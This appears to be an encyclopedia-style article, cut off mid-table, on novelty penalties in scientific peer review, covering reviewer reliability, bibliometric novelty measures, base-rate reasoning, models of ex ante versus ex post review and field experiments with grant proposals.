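# Novelty penalties in scientific peer review and expert panels

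## How expert review works and how novelty is measured

In peer review, researchers judge the work of other researchers. Funding agencies rely on it to decide which projects to pay for, and journals and conferences rely on it to decide which papers to publish. *Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 95% of academic medical research funding passes through peer review. A long-standing complaint is that reviewers impose a novelty penalty, meaning that they give work a lower score, or a lower chance of success, because it is novel, even when it is as good as less novel work.

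The complaint that reviewers penalize novelty is hard to test. Reviewers disagree so often that a good proposal, novel or not, can fail through bad luck. Comparing how reviewers treat novel and conventional work also requires a measure of novelty that does not depend on those reviewers' opinions.

### How a grant panel decides

Grant panels carry out ex ante review, meaning that they judge a proposal before the research is done. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, describe the procedure at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as of May 2023. Some members of the panel first read a proposal on their own. They score it from 1 (best) to 9 on five criteria (significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment) and give it a separate overall score for the impact they expect it to have on its field. Proposals are ranked by the average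 of these preliminary scores, and the worst are dropped without discussion. The panel then meets to discuss the rest, and every voting member gives a final score. NIH ranks the proposals again by their mean final score and funds them from the top down until the money runs out. The score at which that happens is the funding line, though NIH gives some consideration to proposals below it.

Innovation is one of NIH's five review criteria, but panellists decide for themselves how much each criterion counts towards the overall score. Stephan and Franzoni, citing a 2010 NIH analysis of criterion scores, suspect that many give a lot of weight to "approach", which favours feasible projects with convincing preliminary results.

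Other funders organize review differently. For the European Union's Marie Curie grants, a group of about three experts met to discuss each proposal separately, and no common panel compared the proposals. The American Institute of Biological Sciences used larger panels. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations* reports a median of ten reviewers per application, whose average score determined funding.

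### How a journal decides

Journals review work after it is finished, which is called ex post review. An editor reads the submission first and either rejects it immediately or sends it to outside reviewers, usually two or three, who write reports and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then decides. Journals have no funding line and don't require editors to average the reviews, so an editor can publish a paper that one reviewer dislikes or reject one that every reviewer likes.

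In single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are, but authors do not know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. The difference matters for novelty because reviewers may trust a strange idea more when they see a famous name on the paper.

Large computer science conferences combine features of journal and panel review. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 round of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference with double-blind review. Nearly every submission had at least three reviews. Authors replied to the reviews, the reviewers discussed the paper, and an "area chair", much like a journal editor, recommended a decision to more senior chairs. The conference received 9,122 submissions and accepted 2,334.

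### How far reviewers agree

NeurIPS has also produced some of the most direct evidence on how much a decision depends on who reads the paper. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 170 submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated it in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees. The two committees disagreed on 203 of these papers, or 23.0%. They accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so if they had accepted papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them. Real review reduced disagreement by about a third compared with chance, but one committee still rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted.

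Decisions were more arbitrary when selection was stricter. Committees chose 29 papers for talks or special mention in one set of reviews and 25 in the other, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Grant competitions are less selective than this, but often more selective than the conference as a whole. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports typical success rates as low as about 10%.

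The usual measure of reliability for grant reviews is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Researchers conventionally call 0.75 good. Hesselberg and colleagues computed it from 89,284 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found values between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review. Averaging reviews raises reliability. If one review has reliability r, the mean of k reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The funders averaged between 3.5 and 4.7 reviews per application, which brought reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, they would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

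Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015), however, reports high agreement among the experts who scored Marie Curie proposals. The findings may conflict partly because studies use different statistics. Reviewers' scores were closest together at the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, where they were on average 0.54 points from the mean on a seven-point scale, but reliability there was the lowest of the four funders. Its applications all scored within a narrow range, so even small disagreements could change their ranking.

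Reviewers also agree more often about weak proposals than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that, under a hypothetical funding line, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. This matters for novel proposals because their funding is likely to depend on how reviewers choose among the strong applications.

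### Noise, bias and the two kinds of error

Hesselberg and colleagues divide this random disagreement, or noise, into three types taken from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Level noise arises because some reviewers are harsher than others overall. Pattern noise arises because a given reviewer is harsh on a particular kind of proposal, and occasion noise because the same reviewer would give a different score on another day. In the Norwegian data, stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular pairing of reviewer and application. Subject experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

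Bias shifts scores in one direction. Suppose a novel proposal deserves a 5 on a seven-point scale. If five reviewers give it 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, their scores are noisy but the average is right. If all five give it a 4, they agree perfectly but are biased, so high agreement doesn't prove that a review is fair. Adding reviewers reduces noise but not a bias they share.

A novelty penalty is a bias, so a single rejection cannot demonstrate one, even if the rejected work turns out to be great. Random variation in reviewers' judgments also leads to the rejection of good conventional work. The evidence has to come from many novel and conventional cases of comparable quality.

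Noise and bias both lead to errors. A false rejection turns down work that is correct or valuable, and a false acceptance approves work that is wrong or worthless. The number of each depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of claims of a given kind that are correct. If a panel reviews 1,000 unconventional claims with a base rate of 5%, and it rejects 20% of the correct claims and accepts 10% of the wrong ones, it will turn down 10 correct claims and let through 95 wrong ones. With a base rate of 50%, the same panel would turn down 100 correct claims and let through 50 wrong ones. The case for making the reviewers more lenient is much stronger at the higher base rate, even though their skill is the same.

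### Novelty, risk, surprise and correctness

Novelty here means departure from the existing literature, though everyday use of the word is looser. In *How should novelty be valued in science*, Cohen complains that it can now cover anything from showing a well-established phenomenon in a new system to testing an unprecedented hypothesis.

Research risk is the uncertainty about whether a project will succeed, and it does not always rise with novelty. Sequencing the genome of an obscure beetle for the first time is new but nearly certain to work, while another trial of a familiar type of drug for a hard-to-treat disease is not very new and may well fail. Stephan and Franzoni point out that researchers have used novelty as a proxy for risk, partly because risk is hard to measure.

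*A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) describes surprise as the violation of expectations, which depend on the reader, so the same paper may seem new to one person and familiar to another. Correctness is separate from novelty, risk and surprise, and a paper can have all three and still be wrong.

### Four ways to measure novelty

Most measures of novelty are based on the idea that new knowledge comes from combining old pieces of knowledge in new ways. They differ in what counts as a piece of knowledge.

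Keyword measures use the subject terms attached to a paper or proposal. In biomedicine these are usually Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine maintains. A paper with 12 keywords has 12 × 11/2 = 66 keyword pairs. If 6 of those pairs have never appeared in earlier work, the paper's novelty share is 6/66, or 9.1%. Some field experiments with grant proposals use measures of this type.

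The novelty share changes easily with the choice of keywords. If an indexer adds three routine keywords that create no new pairs, the same paper has 105 pairs and its novelty share falls to 5.7%. If one of the original 12 keywords has never appeared before, all 11 of its pairs are new, and those pairs alone give a share of 16.7%. Studies also differ in what they count as unusual. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) distinguishes studies that look for first-ever combinations from those that also weigh how rare a combination is.

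Citation measures treat the journals in a paper's reference list as the pieces. The best-known version comes from Uzzi and colleagues (2013), who asked how often two journals appear together in reference lists compared with what chance would produce. In a later simplification by Lee and colleagues, the commonness of a pair of journals i and j in a given year is

commonness = (N_ij × N) / (N_i × N_j),

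where N_ij is the number of times the two appear as a pair, N_i and N_j are the numbers of pairs that involve each journal, and N is the number of all pairs. A value of 0.25 means that the pair occurs a quarter as often as expected. The paper's score is the negative logarithm of the value at the tenth percentile of its pairs, so that a few odd pairings are enough to make a paper count as atypical. Researchers do not always use the same cut. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) takes the median pair, which Uzzi and colleagues had used to measure how conventional a paper is.

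An alternative measure by Wang and colleagues (2017) counts only journal pairs that have never occurred before and gives more weight to pairs whose journals have little else in common. In the version that later researchers tested, a new pair counts only if another paper reuses it within three years. Pairs that nobody reuses in that time score nothing, which is a problem for a study of neglected ideas.

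Zhao and Zhang describe several text-based measures of novelty. Shibayama and colleagues turn the titles of a paper's references into numerical vectors and measure how far apart the vectors are. Hofstra and colleagues count how many pairs of concepts a doctoral thesis is the first to link. Jeon and colleagues look for papers whose titles are far from those of their nearest neighbours.

The disruption index is calculated from later citations as D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k), where N_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. If these counts are 30, 10 and 60, D is 20/100 = 0.2. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) traces the index to work by Funk and Owen-Smith on patents. A high value suggests that the paper has displaced its predecessors, but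 it depends on how other scientists responded, which no reviewer could have known at the time of review. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) reports correlations close to zero between the index and its own standardised novelty scores, although one of its unstandardised scores reached 0.399. Disruption and novelty should therefore not be treated as the same thing.

### Do the measures match what experts call novel?

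The main test is *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019). It used some 23,000 biomedical papers from F1000Prime, a service in which experts recommend papers and attach tags such as "new finding" or "confirmation". If a measure is valid, papers that score higher on it should get more of the tags that imply novelty and fewer "confirmation" tags. The table gives the percentage change in the expected number of tags when a measure rises by one standard deviation. The keyword measure is the share of single keywords that are new, so the study did not test keyword pairs.

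| Experts' tag | Atypical journal pairs | First-time journal pairs | New keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| New finding | +7.5 | −3.9 | −6.6 |
| Interesting hypothesis | +17.7 | +1.6 | −1.3* |
| Novel drug target | +58.8 | −4.1 | −12.2 |
| Technical advance | +28.8 | −0.1* | −7.8 |
| Confirmation | −13.5 | −0.7* | −3.4 |
| Controversial | −10.4 | +2.4 | −0.9* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

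The measure based on atypical journal pairs relates to the tags as expected, but the other two mostly do not. Even so, the models account for very little of the variation in tags (a pseudo-R² of 2.8% at best), so the score is almost no help in judging an individual paper. The last row shows a more troubling result, which is that papers with atypical references are tagged "controversial" less often. F1000Prime uses that tag for work that challenges established dogma, the kind of work that most concerns critics of peer review. Every paper in the sample also had an expert's recommendation, so the test cannot show how the measures perform on work that experts dismissed.

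A newer test gives keyword pairs modest support. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, call a pair of MeSH terms novel if it is among the most distant 10%. Distance combines how rarely the terms occur together, how different their meanings are and how far apart they are in the MeSH hierarchy. They compared 874 *PLoS ONE* papers that experts had tagged as novel with matched papers without that tag. The mean share of novel pairs was 0.138 for the tagged papers and 0.135 for the others, a gap of about a thirtieth of a standard deviation. The gap was wider for papers tagged as interesting hypotheses (0.157 against 0.135). The regressions pool five rounds of matching and so count each tagged paper five times, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. In the same data, the atypical-pairs score was negatively associated with the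 "new finding" tag, contrary to what Bornmann and colleagues had found.

Other checks that Zhao and Zhang summarise had equally mixed results. When Shibayama and colleagues asked scientists to rate their own papers, their text-based measure matched the ratings for new theories, phenomena and materials, but Zhao and Zhang list no match for new methods. Fontana and colleagues found that the atypical-pairs score overlaps with interdisciplinarity. This seriously complicates the search for a novelty penalty, because a low grade for a paper with atypical references might reflect the reviewers' discomfort with an unfamiliar field. Tahamtan and Bornmann interviewed researchers who wrote landmark papers in the study of science and concluded that the cited references had played little part in the origin of the papers' ideas, though they conducted only a few interviews.

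Random error in a measure of novelty tends to shrink any observed relationship between novelty and reviewers' scores, so a study may find no penalty because it failed to identify the novel work.

More fundamentally, most of these measures are based on a paper's topic or references and leave out its claims. Suppose every textbook says that a certain hormone raises blood pressure, and a paper reports that the hormone lowers it. The paper's keywords, and probably its references, are the same as in hundreds of earlier papers, so its novelty score could be zero. A related problem is that new concepts may not have a keyword yet. Zhao and colleagues mention that the heading "Heme-Binding Proteins" entered MeSH in 2020 and that indexers then attached it to a paper from 2012.

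## Why an unprejudiced reviewer may still mark novel work down

Reviewers can mark down novel work without disliking novelty. If unconventional claims are wrong more often than conventional ones, a reviewer who wants to be right has a reason to trust the unconventional ones less. Grant review can put novel work at a further disadvantage because funders average the scores and reviewers have to judge the research before anyone knows the result.

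### The base-rate argument

The reviewer in the earlier example passes 80% of correct claims and 10% of wrong ones, whether the work is conventional or unconventional. If half of conventional claims are correct, then out of every 1,000 the reviewer passes 400 correct ones and 50 wrong ones, so a conventional claim that passes has a probability of 400/450, or about 0.89, of being correct.

If only 5% of 1,000 unconventional claims are correct, 40 of the 50 correct claims and 95 of the 950 wrong ones pass, so the probability that a passing claim is correct falls to 40/135, or about 0.30. A reviewer who demands better than even odds will reject all 135, including the 40 correct claims.

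By Bayes' rule, passing this review multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by 0.8/0.1 = 8. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which become 8 to 19. A claim that passes reaches even odds only if the base rate is at least 1/9, or about 11%. The outcome is therefore very sensitive to the reviewer's belief about the base rate. If the true rate is 12% but the reviewer thinks it is 5%, the reviewer will reject 96 correct claims in every 1,000 reviewed, even though claims that pass have better than even odds of being correct. The real rate is poorly known, and 5% is only an illustration.

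Stronger evidence can overcome a low base rate. If a second, equally skilled reviewer checks the 135 claims independently, about 32 correct and 9.5 wrong claims will pass, and the probability that a passing claim is correct rises to 0.77. But reviewers trained on the same textbooks are likely to make the same mistakes, in which case the second opinion adds much less.

For the researchers who made the 40 correct claims, this is a novelty penalty, because their claims fail where equally correct conventional claims succeed. But the reviewer is using novelty to estimate whether a claim is right, much as an insurer uses a driver's age to estimate the risk of an accident. Economists call this statistical discrimination. It complicates the evidence on peer review, because lower scores for novel work of equal eventual quality don't by themselves show whether reviewers dislike novelty or have estimated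 the odds correctly.

### Counting the payoff

Even odds are the right threshold only if the gain from backing a correct claim equals the loss from backing a wrong one. If the gain is B and the loss is C, a claim with probability p of being correct is worth backing when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C).

Suppose backing a wrong claim does 1 unit of harm and backing a correct one brings B units of benefit. Of the 135 unconventional claims that pass review, 40 are correct and 95 are wrong, so backing all of them is worthwhile if 40B > 95, which requires B to be above about 2.4. If B is 10, the net gain is 400 − 95 = 305. A reviewer who backs only claims that are at least as likely to be right as wrong gives up that gain.

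Funders with limited money also have to compare these unconventional claims with conventional ones. If a correct conventional claim is worth 1, the 450 that pass have an average net value of (400 − 50)/450 = 0.78. The unconventional claims match that average if a correct one is worth 5, and exceed it if a correct one is worth more.

Reviewers may weigh a proposal's risks more heavily than its strengths. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) had scientists score proposals using mock reviewers' comments, and varied the risks and weaknesses described. A proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did. The experiment concerned research risk, so it applies to novelty only to the extent that novel proposals look riskier.

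The calculation also needs values for p and B, which may not exist for a really new idea. *Uncertainty and risk-taking in science* (Franzoni, 2022) distinguishes high-risk projects from those under "radical uncertainty". A reviewer can look up how often trials of a familiar type of drug have failed, but for a claim unlike any earlier one, it is unclear which past cases to use to estimate the odds.

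Even when the odds are known, a funder can bear risks that an applicant cannot. A researcher who spends several years on one of the 135 claims has a 70% chance of getting nothing. A funder that backs 20 of them can expect about six successes, and the chance that all 20 fail is 0.7037^20, or less than one in a thousand. This assumes the projects fail for unrelated reasons. If all 20 depend on the same doubtful theory, they could easily fail together.

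Most panels judge each proposal separately, not as part of a portfolio. Science|Business reports that the European Commission has experimented with a portfolio approach, partly out of concern that unorthodox proposals divide panels and so score lower. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) examines why investigators, panellists and agencies each tend to avoid risk.

A funder that is willing to take risks may also have difficulty getting researchers to take them. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* attributes part of this difficulty to outsiders being unable to observe how much risk a scientist took or how hard the scientist worked. When a project produces nothing, they can't easily tell whether the idea was risky or the scientist did too little work. Rewarding scientists for results encourages them to work hard, but also to choose safe projects.

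### How averaging treats a divided panel

Suppose three reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 10, with 10 the best. The first proposal gets three 8s, for a mean of 8. The second gets 10, 10 and 3, for a mean of 7.67. Averaging puts the first proposal ahead, although two reviewers gave the second a perfect score. Ranking by the median would reverse the order.

The problem gets worse as the funding line rises, because scores are capped at 10. If a proposal needs a mean of 8 from three reviewers and one gives it a 3, the other two would have to average 10.5, so that reviewer has in effect vetoed it. No single reviewer can get a proposal funded in the same way, because a 10 is only two points above the line.

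*Choose Your Moments* applies this argument to novelty, on the grounds that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. The scientists it surveyed were more willing than agencies to fund proposals that divide reviewers. But the argument only works if novel proposals divide reviewers more than others do, and the evidence for that is mixed. A study of 49 journals found that reviewers disagreed about equally at every level of novelty, though grant reviewers, who have no results to look at, could behave differently.

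Some review systems add an incentive for reviewers to agree with one another. In a pilot at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), applicants reviewed one another's proposals and could earn a bonus for the quality of their reviews. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) warns that the bonus discourages reviewers from supporting a high-risk proposal if they expect the rest of the group to dislike it.

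There are still good reasons to average reviewers' scores. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) compares several ways of combining scores, using 119 proposals for telescope time that had at least six scores each. In each of 1,000 random trials, each proposal's scores were split into two groups, and all the proposals were ranked separately from each group to see how far the two rankings differed. Rankings based on the highest score differed much more than rankings based on the mean. The highest score depends heavily on who happened to read the proposal. As with agreement between reviewers, though, consistency doesn't prove that the rankings are right.

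A golden ticket is a rule that lets one reviewer advance a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, compared rules for giving a fixed number of extra places to some of the 10,625 papers that a large machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. One rule chose the papers with the highest mean scores. Another chose papers with a lone strong supporter, measured by the gap between the two highest scores after adjusting for the mean and the number of reviewers. With extra places equal to 10% of the papers accepted each year, the papers chosen by mean score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The lone-supporter rule did about as well as a lottery.

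Wang also paired papers from the same year that had the same mean score and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated acceptance threshold. Across the 698 pairs with citation data, average citations differed by 0.17 percentile points (interval −2.60 to 2.76). So a high score from one reviewer added little to the mean score as a predictor of average citations.

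This is only indirect evidence about the proposal scored 10, 10 and 3, which has a lone opponent rather than a lone supporter. Wang also ranked papers by the variance of their scores, which captures both kinds of disagreement, and that rule did worse than the mean too, by 4.72 points. A more serious limitation is that the study judged the rules by average citations. Defenders of golden tickets hope to catch a few extraordinary successes, and a rule could do that while performing badly on average. Wang found usable citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers, and the study did not measure how novel the papers were.

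### Why grant review and journal review reward different questions

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, offer a model in which even perfectly rational reviewers discourage unorthodox proposals. They assume that scientists value a result by how much it changes beliefs, which includes making people more confident in a leading theory. The value of an experiment before anyone runs it is then

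value = sum over possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the change in beliefs it would cause).

The formula gives different answers depending on whose probabilities and whose beliefs go into it. An investigator who wants to publish uses her own probabilities but cares about changing her peers' beliefs, because journal reviewers will see the finished result. To win a grant, she has to persuade reviewers who use their own probabilities. If they think her hypothesis is probably false, they expect the experiment to show nothing surprising.

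Gross and Bergstrom illustrate this with an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In their example, 70% of researchers are convinced there is none and 30% are equally convinced there is. A researcher values the result at 1 if it changes her mind and at 0 if it doesn't.

| What the investigator wants | Whose probabilities count | Whose beliefs must change | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
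| To satisfy her own curiosity | Her own | Her own | 0 |
| To publish, if she doubts there is life | Her own | Her peers' | 0.3 |
| To publish, if she believes there is life | Her own | Her peers' | 0.7 |
| A grant, if reviewers consider only what they would learn | The reviewers' | Each reviewer's own | 0 |
| A grant, if reviewers consider what the field would learn | The reviewers' | The field's | 0.42 |

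The last figure is an average across reviewers. Those who expect no life on Mars (70%) value the experiment at 0.3, and those who expect life there (30%) value it at 0.7, which gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The project is therefore worth 0.7 as a future publication to a researcher who believes in Martian life, but at most 0.42 to a grant panel.

The gap between the value an investigator expects from an experiment and the value her peers expect is larger when she is nearly alone in her view. Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example uses the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts, under which a change in belief from probability a to probability b is worth (b − a)². Suppose she is 90% sure of a claim that her peers think has a 5% chance of being true, as in the base-rate example, and an experiment can settle it. If she is right, her peers' belief goes from 0.05 to 1, which is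 worth 0.95² = 0.9025. If she is wrong, it goes from 0.05 to 0, which is worth 0.05² = 0.0025. She expects the experiment to be worth 0.9 × 0.9025 + 0.1 × 0.0025 = 0.81, while her peers expect it to be worth 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.05.

Settling a question on which everyone, including her, puts the odds at 50% is worth 0.25 whichever way it comes out. If she only has to publish, she prefers the unorthodox question, which she expects to be worth 0.81. But if she needs a grant, she has to propose the 50% question, because the reviewers expect the unorthodox one to be worth only 0.05.

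Journal review encourages unorthodox work only up to a point, because most experiments do not settle a question. Suppose an experiment is as reliable as the reviewer in the base-rate example, with positive results for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If a result's value is the square of the change in peers' belief, a positive result that raises their belief in an unorthodox claim from 0.05 to 0.30 has a value of 0.06. The same result would raise belief in an evenly balanced claim from 0.5 to 0.89, for a value of 0.15. Gross and Bergstrom likewise find that investigators avoid questions their peers consider almost settled, because the peers would dismiss a surprising result as a fluke.

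Gross and Bergstrom also simulated a community with varied opinions, in which each of 50 investigators picked the best of 15 random questions. Those who wanted to publish mostly chose questions on which the community was divided and leaned somewhat against them. When investigators wanted grants and reviewers considered only what they themselves would learn, investigators avoided controversies and chose questions that nearly everyone thought were evenly balanced. When reviewers considered what the community would learn, investigators proposed experiments to resolve controversies, provided neither camp was too set in its views. A funder could therefore make some difference just by telling reviewers whose learning to consider. Gross and Bergstrom say that, in their experience, funders often don't specify this.

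Under a format called Registered Reports, a journal reviews a study's design and can agree to publish the study before the results exist. The format is meant to stop authors from reporting only their successes, but Gross and Bergstrom expect, based on their model, that it will bring the caution of grant review into publishing.

As evidence that researchers hold back, Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of scientists who received rapid COVID-19 funding from the Fast Grants programme. Of these, 78% said they would change their research direction "a lot" if their funding were steadier and unconstrained, and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely. The survey is weak support for the model because it records the stated intentions of a select group. The model also leaves out competition between applicants and treats all questions as equally important. Gross and Bergstrom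 do not claim that the caution is bad for science. The panel was right to reject the investigator's proposal if the reviewers' 5% estimate is correct and her 90% estimate is wrong.

### Polanyi's defence of scientific orthodoxy

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended this kind of caution even though it had led other scientists to reject his own theory. In 1914 he began developing a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules gather on the surface of a solid. He proposed that the solid attracts molecules from some distance away, so the gas can form a layer many molecules thick. Irving Langmuir's rival theory, that the layer is one molecule thick, soon became the accepted view. Physicists at the time thought that the forces between atoms were electrical and that this ruled out Polanyi's long-range attraction. Leading scientists, including Albert Einstein and Fritz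 Haber, rejected his theory when he defended it before them in Germany, and he later felt that his career had barely survived.

In 1930 Polanyi and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain how the attraction could work, but chemists were slow to return to Polanyi's theory. It is now a standard approach to adsorption in porous materials such as activated carbon, while Langmuir's theory remains standard where gas molecules bond chemically to a surface.

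Looking back in *Science* in 1963, Polanyi argued that scientists can't work together without a shared view of how nature works, and that they must presume evidence against it is mistaken, even when they can't explain what is wrong with it. He accepted that the authority of this shared view was also "an unceasing menace to scientific progress", but he did not conclude that the experts should have behaved differently.

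The base-rate example supports part of Polanyi's argument. A community that believed every unconventional claim that passed review would accept 95 wrong claims to get 40 right ones, and with no review at all it would accept 950 to get 50. Polanyi's theory would be one of the 40, and he thought the loss was worth bearing. But he gives no reason to think that scientists set their presumption against such claims at the right strength, and one case can't show how many bad theories it kept out. His case also shows a weakness in the calculation. The experts gave his theory a low probability because they all relied on the same incomplete account of atomic forces, so consulting more of them would not have helped.

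### Stanford's case that science has become too conservative

In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that the balance has moved too far towards orthodoxy, though he does not reply to Polanyi directly. He observes that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported well, and he believes that three historical changes have made this failure more likely.

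The first change was the rise of professional science in the middle of the nineteenth century. Earlier researchers mostly lived on private wealth, patronage or another occupation, so they could ignore their colleagues' opinions. Professionals depended on those opinions for their jobs. After the Second World War, governments began to fund academic science through peer-reviewed proposals for particular projects. Stanford argues that professionals previously had to impress their peers with their results but could pursue them however they liked, whereas now they had to convince a panel in advance. In the terms of Gross and Bergstrom's model, science had relied on ex post review and now required ex ante review as well.

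The third change was the growth of large research teams. A team's proposal can be only as bold as its most cautious member will allow, and junior scientists spend longer working on their seniors' ideas. Stanford cites NIH figures showing that the median age at which researchers with PhDs won a first major grant of their own rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Scientists under 40 received more than half of competitive awards in 1980 but less than 17% in 2003.

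These figures show that young scientists had less independence, but not that funded research became less novel. Stanford also relies heavily on complaints from scientists. Because people who lose a competition may blame their loss on conservatism, he gives particular weight to similar complaints from the officials who run the agencies. Their complaints are more persuasive, but they are still opinion. Nobody has counted the radical theories that amateurs conceived before 1850 and compared them with the number today. *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research* (Bedessem, 2019) adds that some conservatism may come from the research process itself, in which case new funding rules would not remove it.

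Stanford does identify a loss that the base-rate example leaves out. The example starts with 1,000 unconventional claims that have already reached a reviewer. If applicants expect rejection and abandon half of them before submission, 25 of the 50 correct ones are never reviewed, and no study of reviewers' scores will detect the loss. Stanford cites a survey in which two-thirds of NSF applicants agreed that the agency was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research because such research was so unlikely to get favourable reviews.

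He admits that funding more work that experts consider misguided would mean funding more failures. He thinks whether this is worthwhile depends partly on scientific realism, the position that our best theories are at least approximately true. Dellsén sets out the reasoning in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*: if current theories are roughly right, radical alternatives are probably wrong, so there may seem to be little reason to look for them. This reasoning implies that the base rate of correct radical claims is low. But even at a base rate of 5%, the claims that pass review are worth backing if the gain from a correct one is more than 2.4 times the loss from a wrong one.

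Polanyi and Stanford disagree less than they seem to, because believing a claim is a separate decision from paying to investigate it. Polanyi was mainly defending the standards scientists use to decide what to believe. A 30% chance of being correct can justify funding an experiment on a theory, even though it is too low to justify putting the theory in a textbook. Stanford would keep peer-reviewed project grants but give a larger share of public money through other routes, such as prizes and support for individual scientists.

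## Field experiments with grant proposals

Novel proposals might score badly because of base rates, averaging and the incentives of grant review. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested whether novel proposals do score worse, using an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. Later experiments tested how reviewers respond to one another's scores, to disagreement and to research risk.

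### The medical-school experiment

The competition asked for ideas about endocrine disease, which affects the hormone system. Each proposal had a single author, was about six pages long and described a hypothesis or approach, not a full research plan. The 12 best won $2,500 each, and the winning ideas formed the basis of a second competition with $1 million in seed grants.

The 142 reviewers were researchers at the same university, with an average of 101 publications. About a third had published on endocrine disease, a third had not but had a co-author who had, and a third had no connection to it. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned each reviewer 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. Reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research from 1 to 10, with 10 the best. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's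 identities. Reviewers also did not know who else was reading a proposal and never met to discuss it, so neither an applicant's name nor a colleague's arguments could influence a score.

The researchers measured intellectual distance, which is how little a reviewer's own field overlaps with the work under review. A librarian gave each proposal MeSH keywords, and the researchers compared these with the keywords on each reviewer's publications. They then ranked all the pairs of reviewer and proposal from closest to most distant. They also ranked the proposals for novelty, based on the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had not already appeared in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers.

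Reviewers were assigned at random, so the same proposal reached both close and distant reviewers, and the experiment can show that distance causes a difference in scores. It can't show this for novelty, because a proposal is equally novel whoever reads it, and novel proposals may also differ from others in topic, presentation or the applicants' ability. The researchers could only adjust for such differences statistically.

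### Closer experts gave lower scores

Reviewers who had never published on endocrine disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. The most intellectually distant reviewers scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest ones (standard error 0.33). This estimate compares scores for the same proposal and adjusts for some reviewers being harsher overall. A proposal with an average score of 5.7 would be expected to score about 5.3 with the closest reviewer and 6.1 with the most distant.

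A difference of this size can decide who gets funded if some proposals go to specialists and others to generalists. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals by the closest reviewer's score alone instead of the average score, proposals moved by an average of 32 places. Much of this movement must be noise, since one ranking relied on a single reviewer. When the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's general harshness and distance, the rankings of the best proposals moved further apart. They took this as a sign that specialists see real differences that others miss. But the adjustment cannot remove noise specific to a pairing of reviewer and proposal, and this noise accounted for most of the disagreement at the Norwegian funders.

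Specialists are harsh on conventional proposals as well as novel ones, so their harshness is not a novelty penalty. A proposal that combines two distant fields could even benefit, since it may have no close expert to find its flaws. In this experiment, the distance between a reviewer's expertise and a proposal's field was almost unrelated to the proposal's novelty (correlation 0.10).

Real panels may also treat closeness differently. Boudreau and colleagues cite Danielle Li's finding that NIH proposals were more likely to win a grant if they cited members of the committee. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss proposals together, so favouritism and persuasion can affect their decisions.

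### How solid is the novelty penalty?

Novel proposals scored lower too, but how much lower depends on the controls used. The table gives the estimated difference in score between the least and the most novel proposal. The main controls are the reviewer, the proposal's topic, the applicant's publications and citations, and features of the proposal such as its length and number of references.

| Controls | Difference in score | Standard error |
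|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.20 |
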